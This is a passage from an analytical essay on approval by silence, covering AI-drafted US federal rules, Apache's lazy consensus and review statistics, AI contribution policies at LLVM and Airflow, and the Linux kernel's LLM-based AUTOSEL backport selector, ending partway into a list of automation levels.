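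DOT had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule, according to a staff member briefed on it. Nobody has reported what errors that draft contained or who checked it. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys, so the plan would have given fewer reviewers more to read.

The demonstration concerned an ordinary proposed rule, which becomes law only after officials consider the comments and issue a final rule. But DOT's pipeline and hazardous-materials agency can also issue direct final rules, which take effect unless someone objects. A provision dated 27 April 2026 in J. J. Keller's *Direct final rule* (2026) allows these for minor substantive changes, new editions of technical standards and later compliance dates, generally with a 60-day comment period. If the agency used AI to draft them, the public might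 be the first to read some of them closely. The people best placed to object would mostly be trade associations and others who already follow the agency's work.

Bridget Dooling, an administrative law professor at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that agencies should try these tools, but "with a lot of skepticism". She was one of the two people who objected to the Energy Department's energy-data rule in 2025. When rules take effect unless someone objects, public review can depend on very few readers like her, and their number does not grow when agencies draft rules faster.

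### The case for letting routine rules through

Legislators could not debate everything. Giving an hour to each of the 1,241 negative instruments of 1999–2000 would have taken the Commons 155 eight-hour days, or about a full year's sittings. Committees could have shared the work, but MPs would still have spent much of their time on uncontroversial amendments, leaving less for the few instruments that deserved debate.

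Direct final rules save American agencies a different kind of work, a second internal review. Under the ordinary process, officials clear a rule inside government before proposing it and again before making it final, even if nobody has objected. A notice in the Federal Register (1996) quotes the view that this second round "wastes time, and should be superfluous". If most of the rules are sound, the 90% or more that drew no objection in a typical year took effect sooner with little harm. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) points out that direct final rules also let an agency test whether it was right to think that nobody cared. If someone does object, the agency has to go through the ordinary process.

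This argument depends on the rule being routine, and the people who want it adopted usually decide whether it is. The Energy Department presented its 2026 expiry rule as noncontroversial, and a group of states objected in a letter that the California Attorney General published. The safeguard worked because state governments employ lawyers to read such notices. There may be no such lawyer to notice a mistake that harms a few thousand tenants in public housing.

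AI also weakens the argument from scarce time. When a rule takes months to write, fewer rules can reach the objection stage at once. Zerzan talked of "flooding the zone" and of getting a draft in 20 minutes. A 30-day comment period protects outsiders much less if they have to divide it among ten times as many rules.

### Why policy errors last longer than code errors

The online shop could catch its double discount with a test that enters the same code twice, which takes seconds and which anyone can repeat after every change. There is no equivalent test for whether a housing regulation goes beyond its statute. Lawyers have to read both, they may disagree, and a court may not settle the question for years. DOGE's documents for HUD listed *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on how courts should interpret statutes, among the criteria for judging compliance. A former Labor Department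 official told FedScoop that it was "infeasible" for a language model to reach reasoned judgments on that basis.

The effects of a bad rule also take longer to appear than those of a software fault, and they are harder to trace. A faulty checkout leaves a log of every order. If a repealed safety requirement would have prevented one accident in five years, no automatic alert links the accident to the repeal, and investigators may blame something else.

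Government rules also take longer to reverse than software changes. Engineers can usually restore the previous version of a program in minutes, although that won't recover money already spent or private data already leaked. Hart-Curran and Kranz explain that an agency generally has to go through rulemaking again to undo a rule, and by then companies may have made investments or dropped plans because of the rule.

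Their examples involve *interim final rules*, the government's equivalent of commit-then-review, which take effect at once and invite comments afterwards. In July 2025 the EPA used one to change a 2024 rule on emissions from iron and steel plants. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the agency had no valid reason to skip prior comment. The EPA issued a final rule in December. In July 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot, and added that even if the agency had acted improperly, "we could provide no meaningful relief for that alleged defect". By then, companies had had months of relief from the original requirements.

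Agencies also often leave review after the fact unfinished. GAO examined 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between 2013 and January 2025. Agencies invited comments on all but one and received comments on 109. For 64 of the 116, they never issued a later final rule, in which they would normally have responded to the comments.

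## Lazy consensus in open-source projects

Software developers can undo most changes far more easily than an agency can repeal a rule, and open-source projects rely on this when they treat silence as approval. The Apache Software Foundation wrote the best-known rules for this practice. Its developers discuss changes on public mailing lists, so researchers have been able to count how many changes drew a comment and measure how quickly the comments came.

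### Apache's rules

Contributors who act by lazy consensus at Apache announce their plans on a public mailing list and usually wait 72 hours for objections. The Apache Software Foundation asks objectors to give a legitimate reason and be open to discussing alternatives.

Under the Apache Software Foundation's voting rules, a −1 from a qualified voter on a code change is a veto, which stands until that voter withdraws it. The voter has to give a technical justification, for instance that the change opens a security hole or slows the program down. Without one, the veto has no weight. If people disagree about whether a justification is valid, the committee that manages the project decides, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Glossary*.

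The requirement to justify a veto discourages capricious ones, but it also makes objecting harder for a reviewer who suspects a problem and can't yet prove it. Such a reviewer can vote −0.5 on Apache's scale, which means that the voter dislikes an idea but "can't find any rational justification for my feelings". That vote doesn't block a change, whereas at the UN in 2020 any letter of disagreement was enough to block a decision.

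Apache does not allow lazy consensus for code changes under review-then-commit, where a change normally needs three +1 votes and no veto. Apache's sample email, in which a developer says they will commit a bug fix in three days unless someone objects, therefore applies only to projects that do not require review before a commit.

Releases need explicit votes too. At least three people must vote in favor, and the release manager's support counts only if the manager votes. *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* (bimargulies, 2010), a post on the foundation's blog, explains that projects vote on important decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releases, and that many use lazy consensus for routine, reversible ones.

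At Apache, people can still object after the deadline. The Apache Incubator, which prepares new projects to join the foundation, teaches this with a fictional case. A project announces that it will merge an analytics module in 72 hours, hears no objections and merges it. Two days later, a mentor who had been traveling objects that the module creates licensing problems. Players gain points for reopening the discussion and temporarily removing the module, and lose points for insisting that the deadline settled the matter. At the UN, by contrast, diplomats said an American objection to the vaccine resolution arrived just too late to count.

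An Apache Software Foundation guide written mainly for these new projects also lists "silence misread as agreement" as a common mistake, because silence may hide confusion or apathy. It recommends asking for feedback.

### Commit first, remove later

Some Apache projects skip the wait for routine changes and use commit-then-review, in which developers commit code before others review it and must remove it if someone later vetoes it. The Apache HTTP Server Project, which makes a widely used web server, allows this for ordinary patches. Developers planning a major change must first give 48 hours' notice and obtain consensus approval. Changes to older versions of the server also need approval before anyone commits them.

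A slide titled *Commit-then-Review 1998* lists the problems that led to the policy, including the main developers' fragmented time and a mismatch between when people reviewed and when they worked. The Apache Software Foundation acknowledges in its glossary that commit-then-review may let more bugs through because review isn't mandatory.

A flaw can survive commit-then-review for the same reasons it survives a silence deadline, but it is in the code before anyone reviews it. At Apache this mostly affects other developers, because the public gets the software through releases, which need those three votes. The online shop may have no such second check. If it puts merged code straight into use, customers can use their discounts twice until someone notices.

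### How many changes drew a comment

*Open source software peer review practices* (Rigby, German and Storey, 2008) studied both policies at the Apache web server and concluded that the project's reviews were efficient and effective. A small group of experts chose what to review, and they reviewed small, self-contained changes early and often.

*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) extended earlier work to six large projects. Between 1996 and 2005, 74% of the roughly 4,600 patches mailed to the Apache server's list received a reply, compared with only 8% of the roughly 32,000 commits made in the same period.

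| Project | Mailed patches that drew a reply | Commits that drew a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Subversion | 97% | 8% |
| Apache web server | 74% | 8% |
| Gnome | 67% | not measured |
| Linux | 56% | not applicable |
| KDE | 36% | 3% |
| FreeBSD | 34% | 6% |

These figures exclude code reviews that KDE and Gnome did in other tools. Subversion's 97% is due in large part to one developer, who reviewed every incoming patch until others picked up the habit.

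By convention, developers on these lists comment only when they have something to add, so Rigby and colleagues took a reply to a commit as a sign that someone had found a possible problem. The other 92% of Apache's commits got no reply, which could mean that reviewers read them and found nothing wrong or that nobody read them.

Some evidence suggests that Apache's reviewers kept up with the commits. Months with more commits also had more commit reviews, with a correlation of 0.80, so the policy did not turn into the "commit-then-whatever" that one developer had feared. But a group that always read half of the commits would produce much the same correlation as a group that read all of them. Apache also had only about nine commits a day, a light load by the standards of coding agents.

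When reviewers replied, they usually did so within hours. Depending on the project, the median time to a first reply was 2.3 to 6.5 hours for a mailed patch and 1.9 to 4.0 hours for a commit. Only 2% to 5% of the reviews of mailed patches began more than a week after the patch arrived. A 72-hour window would therefore have been long enough for most first replies, and doubling it would have added few. These figures don't show that reviewers found most of the flaws, because the study counted replies to the original email, not bugs that users reported months later.

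### What happened to ignored patches

Patches that nobody answered at first rarely got a review later. Rigby and Storey (2011), in *Understanding broadcast based peer review on open source software projects*, studied review in which a change goes to hundreds of people and nobody in particular has to respond. Developers told them they would rather ignore a patch than rush through it and miss an important flaw. It was then up to the patch's author to press for a review, according to *Live Blog from ICSE* (2011), a listener's notes on Rigby's conference talk.

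This is a sensible habit when a patch needs someone's approval. An ignored patch stays out of the code, and its author can send it again. If silence counts as approval after a deadline, an ignored patch goes in, and its author has no reason to ask again for a review. If Apache had applied such a deadline to every mailed patch, about a quarter would have gone in without any response. Rigby and Storey concluded that broadcast review works well in practice despite concerns about ignored changes, but that is probably partly because an ignored patch couldn't break anything.

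Much of the reviewing also depended on very few people. In a typical month, 16 people commented on 18 Apache commits. A reviewer at the 95th percentile took part in 13 of those reviews (72%), and the top 5% of 16 people is about one person. If that person were away, almost as many people would be reading the mailing list, but much less review might take place.

### When everyone can review

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency of each member of a group to leave a task to the others. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a remedy at Meta, where authors can send a change to a whole team for review instead of to a particular person. The test, in spring 2023, covered 12,500 authors, half of whom could still have a change assigned only to a team. When one of the other half sent a change only to a team, the reviewer recommendation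 system also assigned a named reviewer, chosen at random from the three people it ranked as most suitable.

Changes with a named reviewer spent 11.6% less time in review. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly, so they do not seem to have rushed. One developer worried that the assignments would take time away from other work, but changes that already had a named reviewer did not slow down significantly. Meta then adopted the system for all changes sent only to a team.

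A change at Meta needs at least one acceptance to ship, so the author has to wait if a team neglects it. If silence counted as approval after a deadline, some of those neglected changes would merge without anyone reading them. The experiment is good evidence that naming a reviewer gets changes reviewed sooner, but it did not measure how many bugs the reviewers caught.

In *Broadcast vs. Unicast Review Technology*, Foundjem, Khomh and Adams studied bugs in five Apache projects that moved from mailing lists, where every subscriber saw each patch, to JIRA, a tracking tool that sent patches to assigned reviewers. Patches from the mailing-list period were more likely to have a bug after release, although they were no larger. Assigned review was slower, unlike at Meta, and patches went through more rounds of revision. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assignment, because JIRA also made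 it easier to comment on particular lines and the projects may have changed in other ways over the same years.

A longer notification list may achieve little. In the first example of the four-probability model, one reviewer looks at 60% of flawed changes, and 76% of all flawed changes pass. Suppose the shop adds two colleagues to the list, and each of the three now looks only 20% of the time because the others might. If their chances of finding and reporting a flaw stay the same, each stops 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%, of flawed changes. If they work independently, 0.92³, or 78%, of flawed changes get past all three.

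Tripling its reviewers has made the shop's review slightly worse. The total amount of reading is the same, but some changes now get two or three readers while 51% (0.8³) get none, up from 40%. Each reviewer would have to read about 26% of changes, instead of 20%, to leave no more unread than the engineer did working alone.

### Rust's final comment period

The volunteers who develop the programming language Rust combine explicit approval with approval by silence. They make major decisions through written proposals, and most of the responsible team must approve a proposal before silence can count as consent. A team member asks a bot to start the process, and the bot creates a checkbox for each member. Once members have ticked "enough boxes", according to the Rust language team, the proposal enters its *final comment period*. If nobody raises a concern before that period ends, the decision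 is final.

Rust's wider process is stricter and requires every member of the responsible subteam to sign off. The project then opens a widely advertised comment period of ten calendar days, so that it includes at least five business days. Most periods are quiet, but sometimes someone raises a substantial new argument and the proposal goes back for more work.

Rust's sign-off seems to make people read proposals. According to the project, this is often when many subteam members first review a proposal in full depth. The sign-off also makes later silence easier to interpret, because the people responsible have already approved the proposal and only outsiders' views have to be inferred. The OSCE gets a similar benefit from requiring its states to discuss a draft before a silence period begins.

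The disadvantage is that a proposal can stall while it waits for busy people. In *PSA*, a discussion of the procedure on a Rust forum, one participant estimated that about 80 issues that tagged them changed every day, and said that most days they didn't even scan those issues. A missing tick from someone this busy can hold up a proposal, whereas under plain lazy consensus their silence would help approve it. Accepting enough ticks instead of all of them is a reasonable compromise, because it lets a proposal proceed when one or two people are away. Several ticks and a ten-day wait would still be too much for an ordinary bug fix.

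### What AI contributions change

Lazy consensus depends on three conditions: there are few enough proposals to read, reviewers know the authors and can get answers from them, and mistakes are easy to undo. The first two don't hold for AI contributions, and the third holds less well.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Inside Infra May 2026* (2026) describes a flood of AI-generated pull requests that projects struggle to evaluate in time. If those projects accepted changes after three days of silence, they would approve by default any pull requests they had no time to evaluate.

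Reviewers may also have less reason to look at AI-written changes. Dan, a reviewer for the mapping-software library GDAL, wrote in *RFC111 AI/LLM tool policy* (2026) that he reviews mainly to train newcomers who might one day become maintainers. When a contributor uses AI to write the code, Dan feels that he can at best improve the code. In the model's terms, a volunteer who reviews for this reason will have a lower *a* for AI-written changes, however many flaws the changes contain.

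Getting answers from the author is harder too. On an Apache mailing list in January 2026, one developer complained of contributors who did not understand their generated code and answered questions with more incorrect AI output. Andrew (2026) replied that the DataFusion project had seen the same thing, and argued that reviewers would work more efficiently by using the AI tools directly. Unfamiliar authors may also get less feedback. *How Developer Coreness Influences the Patch-Review Process* found that more central developers were usually more likely to get a response, at least in projects that systematically sent all new patches to a mailing list. If so, silence is weaker evidence of approval when reviewers know less about the author.

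Reverting a commit has changed the least, since it takes the same command whoever wrote the commit. But someone has to notice the flaw first, and by then an agent may have built a dozen other changes on top of the flawed commit. Apache's glossary also recommends that the original committer normally do the reverting, so a project that lets agents commit would need to name a person for that job.

### Putting a human yes before the review

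Some projects have responded by making contributors review AI output before anyone else has to. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, received more AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The policy LLVM adopted requires contributors to read and review everything an AI tool has written before asking another project member to look at it. They must also label substantial AI-generated content and be able to answer questions about their work.

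LLVM's policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. The project's council has approved one exception so far, a bot that helps maintain a set of build files. In general, LLVM holds that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. If a change seems to break the policy, maintainers can reply with a standard message asking the contributor to justify it, which puts the work back on them.

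LLVM has in effect added a second explicit approval, given by the contributor, whose time is less scarce than the maintainers'. But nobody can see whether the contributor read the code, so this approval can also be a rubber stamp. Maintainers can test it by asking questions, but lazy consensus doesn't require anyone to do so.

The Apache Software Foundation leaves more to its individual projects. Its *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance* makes contributors responsible for disclosing others' copyrighted material and identifying its license. The foundation's unofficial draft, *Policy recommendations*, adds that contributors should review AI-generated code, understand it and be able to explain it. Projects may adopt, adapt or ignore this advice. A proposed rule at Apache Polaris would require authors to understand the implementation "end-to-end".

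In a March 2026 discussion about the database Apache Cassandra, Shailaja (2026) opposed a ban on AI pull requests and argued that review policies and automated checks should be enough to catch poor work. That is reasonable as long as a person has to approve each change. If silence counts as approval, automated checks may be the only safeguard left, and the double discount passed them.

The developers of Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs, have used lazy consensus to adopt an AI tool. On Friday 6 March 2026, Jarek Potiuk (2026) proposed checking pull requests from outside contributors and returning to draft status any that failed the project's quality checks. He gave people until Tuesday night to object, and nobody did. The plan fitted the old assumptions behind lazy consensus well, because it was a single proposal, its author was there to answer questions, and anyone can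 easily move a pull request out of draft.

Potiuk did not trust the tool's output in the same way. Although most of its checks followed fixed rules and it used an AI model on at most about 15% of the pull requests in a batch, he decided himself what to post. He went through about 100 pull requests in under an hour and returned 30 to draft. A few of the AI's assessments were "significantly wrong", and he said he would not post them. He averaged about 35 seconds per pull request, so he may have missed others.

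## Machine-selected patches in the Linux kernel

Airflow's developers used silence once, to adopt a tool, and Potiuk then checked its output. In the Linux kernel, silence is enough to approve each bug fix that a tool selects. The tool, AUTOSEL, picks fixes to copy into older versions of the kernel. Sasha Levin, who helps maintain those versions, emails each pick to the people concerned and applies it unless someone objects. The kernel developer Ted Ts'o points out in *Quote of the week* that neural networks have helped choose these fixes since at least 2018. This makes AUTOSEL the closest precedent for approving AI proposals by silence.

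AUTOSEL selects patches that a developer has already written and a maintainer has accepted into the main kernel. The people who get the email therefore need to judge only whether the change also belongs in an older kernel, which is a narrower question than the engineer at the online shop faces. The earlier review makes it safer to treat their silence as approval, much as the budget committee's work did for the General Assembly.

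### How a fix reaches the stable kernels

Mainline, the main version of Linux, takes both new features and bug fixes. Maintainers also keep older *stable* versions for people who value reliability over features, and these are supposed to receive little except fixes. *PatchNet* (Hoang, Lawall and colleagues, 2019) describes how a fix usually reaches them. The fix enters mainline first, and its developer or maintainer adds a "Cc: stable" tag to the description. The stable maintainers then backport the fix, meaning they copy it into the older versions that have the bug. Under the kernel's rules a stable patch must fix a real bug that can affect users, be obviously correct and stay within 100 lines.

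People often forget the tag or disagree about when to use it. Between 2011 and 2017, maintainers backported 10% of commits to x86 processor code but only 4% of those to ARM code. The figure was 17% for USB drivers, whose maintainer also looked after the stable kernels, and between 6% and 8% for graphics, network and SCSI storage drivers. Hoang and colleagues assumed that similar kinds of code have similar numbers of bugs, so they took this variation as a sign that fixes were being missed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a stable kernel maintainer, made the same case for AUTOSEL in a 2023 exchange with Biggers, saying that some major subsystems never tag anything.

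AUTOSEL handles the untagged commits in roughly these steps:

1. The tool goes through new mainline commits and picks those that look like fixes.
2. Levin emails each pick to the people named in the patch and usually to the relevant mailing lists.
3. Anyone who thinks the patch doesn't belong in a stable kernel can reply, and Levin can drop it.
4. If nobody objects within the window, nominally seven days in 2023, he adds the patch to the queue for the next stable releases.
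5. The maintainers publish the queued patches once more for a general review and then release them.

### From word statistics to language models

Lawall and Levin (2018) presented the first version of the tool, which used word statistics and an early neural network, in a talk, *Building Stable Kernel Trees with Machine Learning*. Such a tool learns from the record of earlier backports, which Hoang and colleagues warn is noisy. The record includes patches that only add support for a new device and lacks the fixes that everyone overlooked. A model trained on it may therefore learn the maintainers' omissions along with their judgment.

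In May 2025 Levin announced a complete rewrite of the tool based on large language models, including Claude and models from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Levin explained how it works at a conference, as Corbet (2025) reports in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*. The tool turns every past commit into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and uses these lists to find earlier commits that resemble a new one. Several language models then vote on whether to backport the new commit. If enough vote yes, it goes to the human maintainers.

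Levin told the conference that someone has to review about 100 patches a day for the stable kernels, of which perhaps five or ten are suitable. With so few suitable patches, even an accurate tool makes many wrong picks. If seven patches in 100 are suitable, and the tool finds 90% of those but wrongly picks 5% of the rest, it makes about 6.3 good picks and 4.7 bad ones a day, so 42% of its picks are wrong. These error rates are invented, but one maintainer had the self-described "very subjective" impression that easily half of an early batch from the new version were false positives.

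Most bad picks are probably harmless, since they already work in mainline. They still add to what maintainers have to read, and some break things.

### An objection that did not count

The best-documented failure involves a commit known by its identifier, 66f99628eb24. AUTOSEL picked it after it had spent only four days in mainline, and it was in all the long-term stable kernels after twelve. The developer Eric Biggers (2023), in *Re: AUTOSEL process*, listed what had gone wrong:

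- Nothing about the commit indicated that it fixed a bug.
- Someone had replied to the AUTOSEL email to say that the commit was broken.
- A separate thread had already reported a regression from it, meaning that it broke something that used to work.
- Another patch to correct the commit was already pending.

Biggers added that anyone could easily have found the last two by searching the public archive of kernel mailing lists.

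This reviewer looked at the change, found the flaw and objected, but the commit went out anyway. The four-probability model does not allow for this, because it assumes that every objection stops the change, as any objection did at the UN in 2020. Applying it to AUTOSEL requires a fifth probability, *h*, that the person running the process acts on the objection. A flawed change then passes with probability 1 − *a·d·s·h*. If that person fails to act on one objection in ten, the share of flawed changes that pass in the model's first example rises from 76% to about 78%.

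The increase is small, but it comes entirely from flaws that a reviewer had already found and reported. Explicit approval handles lost email better, because the patch stays out of the kernel if a maintainer's reply never arrives, whereas under approval by silence it goes in.

Levin accepted that mistakes happen but disagreed that the process was broken. He said Kroah-Hartman checks again for pending fixes before each release, after Levin has queued the patches. That check did not stop commit 66f99628eb24. Levin also asked for a mechanism that could tell him "with 100% confidence" whether a commit fixes a bug. Biggers answered that uncertainty was no reason to rush out commits that showed no sign of fixing anything.

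### Seven days, fourteen or five

They soon began arguing about the length of the review window. Levin said developers had agreed some years earlier that seven days was enough. Biggers pointed out that in this case the seven days had run from the email to the release, so a maintainer could take a week's vacation and return to find that a commit they would have rejected was in every long-term kernel. The kernel developer Matthew Wilcox also thought seven days was too short, because people have to be able to take holidays.

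Levin did not mind a longer window but doubted that it would matter. "We don't end up getting too many replies past the 7 day window," he wrote. He promised to try 14 days for a few months and see whether anything changed. Biggers later had to ask about the change because, as he told Levin, "you are the only person who can change your own policy." On 30 March, a month later, Biggers reported that recent patches still seemed to get seven days. One apparently got five, as Levin had emailed it on 14 March and committed it to the stable queue on the 19th. That patch still had to go through the general stable review, so it had more than five days before release.

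The shortage of late replies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Levin would also get fewer late replies if maintainers read fewer of the patches. Suppose that AUTOSEL picks 1,000 flawed patches, and that 95% of the maintainers who read their email do so within a week. Maintainers would read 30 patches late if they read 600 in total, but only five if they read 100. In both cases, 5% of the replies would be late.

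Rigby and colleagues found that few reviews of mailed patches start after the first week. This supports Levin's view that a second week would bring few extra replies from people who were going to reply anyway, but it doesn't show how many patches nobody read. Levin's count of late replies would also miss any maintainer who comes back from vacation, finds a patch already released, and reports a bug or sends a correction instead of answering the old email.

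Other developers doubted that many people were looking at the patches. Willy Tarreau (2023), a former stable maintainer, noted that AUTOSEL patches are sent out publicly twice, once as picks and once in the stable review, and that both rounds are "a bit quiet". He was defending Levin against Biggers's proposal to send reviewers more detail about each pick. Tarreau saw no reason to think that emails that required more work would get more replies.

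A longer window also gives a commit more time in mainline, where users may run into its flaws even if nobody reads the email. Biggers wanted this, but he added that it would help only if Levin checked for new corrections when he applied the patch as well as when he sent the email. Levin (2023) replied that very few people run the test versions of mainline, so many regressions are found only after a commit reaches the stable kernels. If he is right, a second week in mainline would expose fewer flaws than Biggers hoped. It might still have helped with 66f99628eb24, since people had found that flaw before the release.

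In another exchange, a developer asked for AUTOSEL to wait until around the fourth release candidate before picking up untagged changes. Levin argued that this could backfire. By his figures, commits from later release candidates were three times as likely to introduce a regression. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, had attributed this to late fixes being more complex. If so, the figures are of little use in judging whether an early commit becomes safer with a few more weeks of use.

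### Do machine-selected patches break more?

Levin asked his critics for regression rates instead of anecdotes, and he produced some himself. He ran a script on the Linux 5.15 stable series to find commits that later needed fixing. He excluded problems that were fixed in the same release, since those never reached users.

| Commits in the 5.15 stable series | Total | Caused a regression | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
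| With a stable tag | 3,676 | 170 | 4.62% |
| Without a stable tag | 10,553 | 434 | 4.11% |

In these figures, the untagged commits were slightly safer. But the figures do not measure AUTOSEL, and Biggers raised three objections to using them as if they did.

The untagged group also contains commits that people requested because they solved a problem. Those have often been in mainline for a long time, so they should cause fewer regressions and could hide a high regression rate among AUTOSEL's picks. For example, if AUTOSEL supplied half of the untagged commits and the other half regressed at 2%, AUTOSEL's rate would be 6.2%.

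Biggers also argued that the rate should be calculated per fix, since nearly all tagged commits fix something and many AUTOSEL picks don't. If only half of AUTOSEL's picks were real fixes, a rate of 4.11% per commit would be 8.2% per fix. Levin asked how Biggers knew what share of the picks were real fixes, and neither of them had a number.

The third objection concerns regressions that the script misses. AUTOSEL sometimes picks the second or a later patch of a series without the earlier ones it depends on. The patch that started the argument, on 26 February 2023, was an example, and Biggers replied to it within 25 minutes. Maintainers who later add the missing patch usually don't label it as a correction, so the script doesn't count the regression. Levin agreed that this happens, but said that he and his colleagues usually drop such picks. He also conceded that the numbers were "pretty skewed".

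No good comparison seems to have been made, then or since. A fair one would separate AUTOSEL's picks from the other untagged commits, compare them with tagged commits that had spent as long in mainline, and count missing prerequisites. Tarreau suggested a modest first step, stating in each stable release how many patches came from AUTOSEL. Levin asked how many bugs AUTOSEL's picks had fixed, but there is no good count of those either. A tool that caused slightly more breakage than human taggers might still be worth having if it caught thousands of fixes they had forgotten. Biggers himself called AUTOSEL "absolutely needed", but he wanted it to choose fewer patches, with more confidence.

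Manual work also causes serious problems. In March 2023, Kroah-Hartman noted that a weekend of trouble with the stable releases had come from patches that people had tagged by hand. Three years later, Levin blamed his own manual steps for a faulty stable release, according to messages quoted by the LWN commenter rolexhamster (2026) under the heading *no codified stable release process?*.

### Who can opt out

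Takashi Iwai (2018), who maintains the kernel's sound code, said in *Stable trees and release time* that AUTOSEL usually picked patches he had left untagged on purpose. Most were harmless, but he wasn't sure they qualified as stable fixes. He asked for AUTOSEL to require manual approval in areas where developers tag carefully, and to keep approval by silence for areas where nobody looked after stable fixes.

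The kernel adopted part of this idea, but it put the burden on maintainers, since AUTOSEL covers a subsystem unless its maintainer asks for an exemption. In May 2025 Kroah-Hartman wrote that many subsystems were already on the list of files and directories to ignore because they tag their fixes properly. A maintainer who doesn't read AUTOSEL's emails is unlikely to ask for an exemption, so the subsystems where silence is the weakest evidence of approval are probably among those still covered.

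The developers of KVM, the kernel's virtualization code, chose something close to what Iwai wanted. A script still suggests patches, but the maintainer has to approve each one explicitly. They had found that most suggestions were good but too many were unwanted for approval by silence to be safe.

This arrangement soon produced the opposite failure. On 14 June 2022 Levin proposed six KVM patches, and a week later he sent a reminder. Nothing happened until 3 August, when Jann Horn of Google asked why the patches were still missing (Horn, 2022). The maintainer, Paolo Bonzini (2022), replied 48 minutes later that he had missed the whole batch, and he approved all six, 50 days after Levin had proposed them. One of the patches closed a security hole that Debian's *CVE-2022-39189* lists as fixed in version 5.18.17.

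Individual developers can also opt out. In July 2025 Eric Biederman (2025), a longtime kernel developer, complained about an AUTOSEL email and said he would reject any more like it. Levin added him to a list of people the tool should skip. The filter checks who wrote or signed off a patch, and Biederman had done neither for this one, so it may not have spared him the email. Biederman expected honoring his request properly to exempt most of the core kernel.

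Exemptions like these save annoyed experts some time, but they also make the process look better than it is. If the people who object most often opt out, the objection rate falls even though the tool's choices in the remaining areas are no better.

Some who stay don't bother to object. A developer with the username ljs told Kroah-Hartman that AUTOSEL had picked patches from one of their series. The picks weren't wrong, ljs wrote, "just kinda pointless", "which is why I didn't comment on them." To Levin, that silence would have looked the same as agreement with every pick.

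### Explanations that "may be completely bogus"

The first version of AUTOSEL gave no reasons for its picks. After the 2025 rewrite, developers asked to see the language models' reasoning, and Levin began including it in the emails. This could have made objecting easier, since a reader can check a stated reason more quickly than they can work out why a patch was picked.

Biederman's complaint was about one of these explanations, which accompanied a patch on how the kernel uses swap space when a computer goes to sleep. He wrote that the explanation read like a plea from an impatient human and was clearly wrong. Levin agreed that it was flawed and said that he hadn't read it. He usually took the model's output as a "Yes/No" signal and looked at the explanation only when he didn't understand why the tool had picked a patch. He said that the patch itself clearly fixed a problem.

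Levin also said that people review and test the patches manually before including them. Biederman doubted that there was much manual review. He suspected that people glance at many of the changes and ignore them because they don't know what is going on or because the change seems too minor. He also objected that the patch, though small, was not obviously correct, and that there was no sign anyone had tested it with kexec, a way of starting a new kernel from a running one. He thought such changes need more use in mainline and some human judgment before anyone backports them.

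Levin promised to label the explanations as a language model's work, and the label became "LLM Generated explanations, may be completely bogus". This label is more honest than HUD's description of its spreadsheet as a "thorough analysis". It may discourage people from trusting the explanations too much, but it also gives busy maintainers a good reason not to read them.

Some emails suggest that a pick could reach the list without any favorable explanation. In 2025 AUTOSEL proposed a cleanup by Nathan Chancellor for version 6.17, but the attached analysis gave the backport status as "NO", because the patch fixed no bug, and recommended rejecting it. Several models vote on each commit, so this analysis may have come from one that was outvoted. If nobody had replied, the patch would have been approved despite that recommendation. In a batch of 85 patches that Levin (2026) sent on 20 April, one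 email carried only "Error: Failed to generate final synthesis" where the explanation should have been.

By then the explanations had become very long. One for an 18-line fix to the kernel's tracing code goes through nine phases, from the wording of the commit message to the history of the code and the risk of backporting the fix. A maintainer could read the patch much faster than the explanation. With 85 patches in a batch, few people can have read every explanation.

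A good analysis can still fail to help, as happened with a March 2026 batch that begins with a graphics patch Levin sent under *drm/amd/display*. Another patch in it made the kernel reject incomplete messages from keyboards, game controllers and similar devices, because padding them out could corrupt memory. The analysis rated the risk as very low, but it also quoted the maintainer's remark that they could "say sorry if we break some devices later on" and listed the behavior of such devices as unverified. On 30 March, six days after the email, Thorsten Leemhuis, who tracks kernel regressions, replied that the change had stopped the GPD Win 5, a handheld games computer, from working.

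When Leemhuis wrote, a seven-day window would still have been open, but a five-day one would have closed. He also linked to a correction whose message identifier dates it to 24 March, the day of AUTOSEL's email. As in 2023, a correction was pending during the window, and a person had to point it out.

The newer tool can do some of the checking that Biggers asked for. In the batch with Chancellor's cleanup, it found that another patch was one of a pair and warned that the second would not build without the first. Biggers had complained about missing prerequisites of this kind. But for a fix to Microsoft's virtualization driver in March 2026, the tool skipped the mailing-list search "for efficiency", on the grounds that the commit was clearly a fix. Its analysis of the tracing patch records that anti-bot software had blocked the tool from parts of the mailing-list archive. That archive contains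 objections and regression reports, so a tool that can't search it could miss another case like 66f99628eb24.

This kind of analysis is used to decide whether a fix belongs in an older kernel, which is a smaller job than searching the code for new bugs. An audience member at the 2025 conference suggested using the same system to look for bugs in patches before they enter mainline. Levin said it could do that, but that language models were still too expensive. Tim Bird, also in the audience, asked whether people might trust the models too much and miss errors. Levin replied that the models can be wrong, but that humans often are too.

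Developers still catch problems that the tool misses. For another patch in the April 2026 emails, a developer replied that it made sense only in kernels with a feature that the older version lacked. On 21 May, a month after AUTOSEL's email, Levin (2026) answered, "ack, dropped." At least some picks in 2026 could therefore be withdrawn long after seven days.

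## Experiments in which a machine acts unless the operator vetoes

Nobody knows how many bad patches the kernel's maintainers would have stopped if AUTOSEL had needed their approval for each one. Researchers can answer this kind of question with experiments, because they can give people the same task under an approval rule and a veto rule, and know in advance which of the machine's proposals are wrong. Most of these experiments put people in charge of simulated unmanned aircraft and give them seconds rather than days to object.

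### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people work with remotely controlled undersea vehicles. They described ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer, and human factors researchers still use versions of their list:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
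3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
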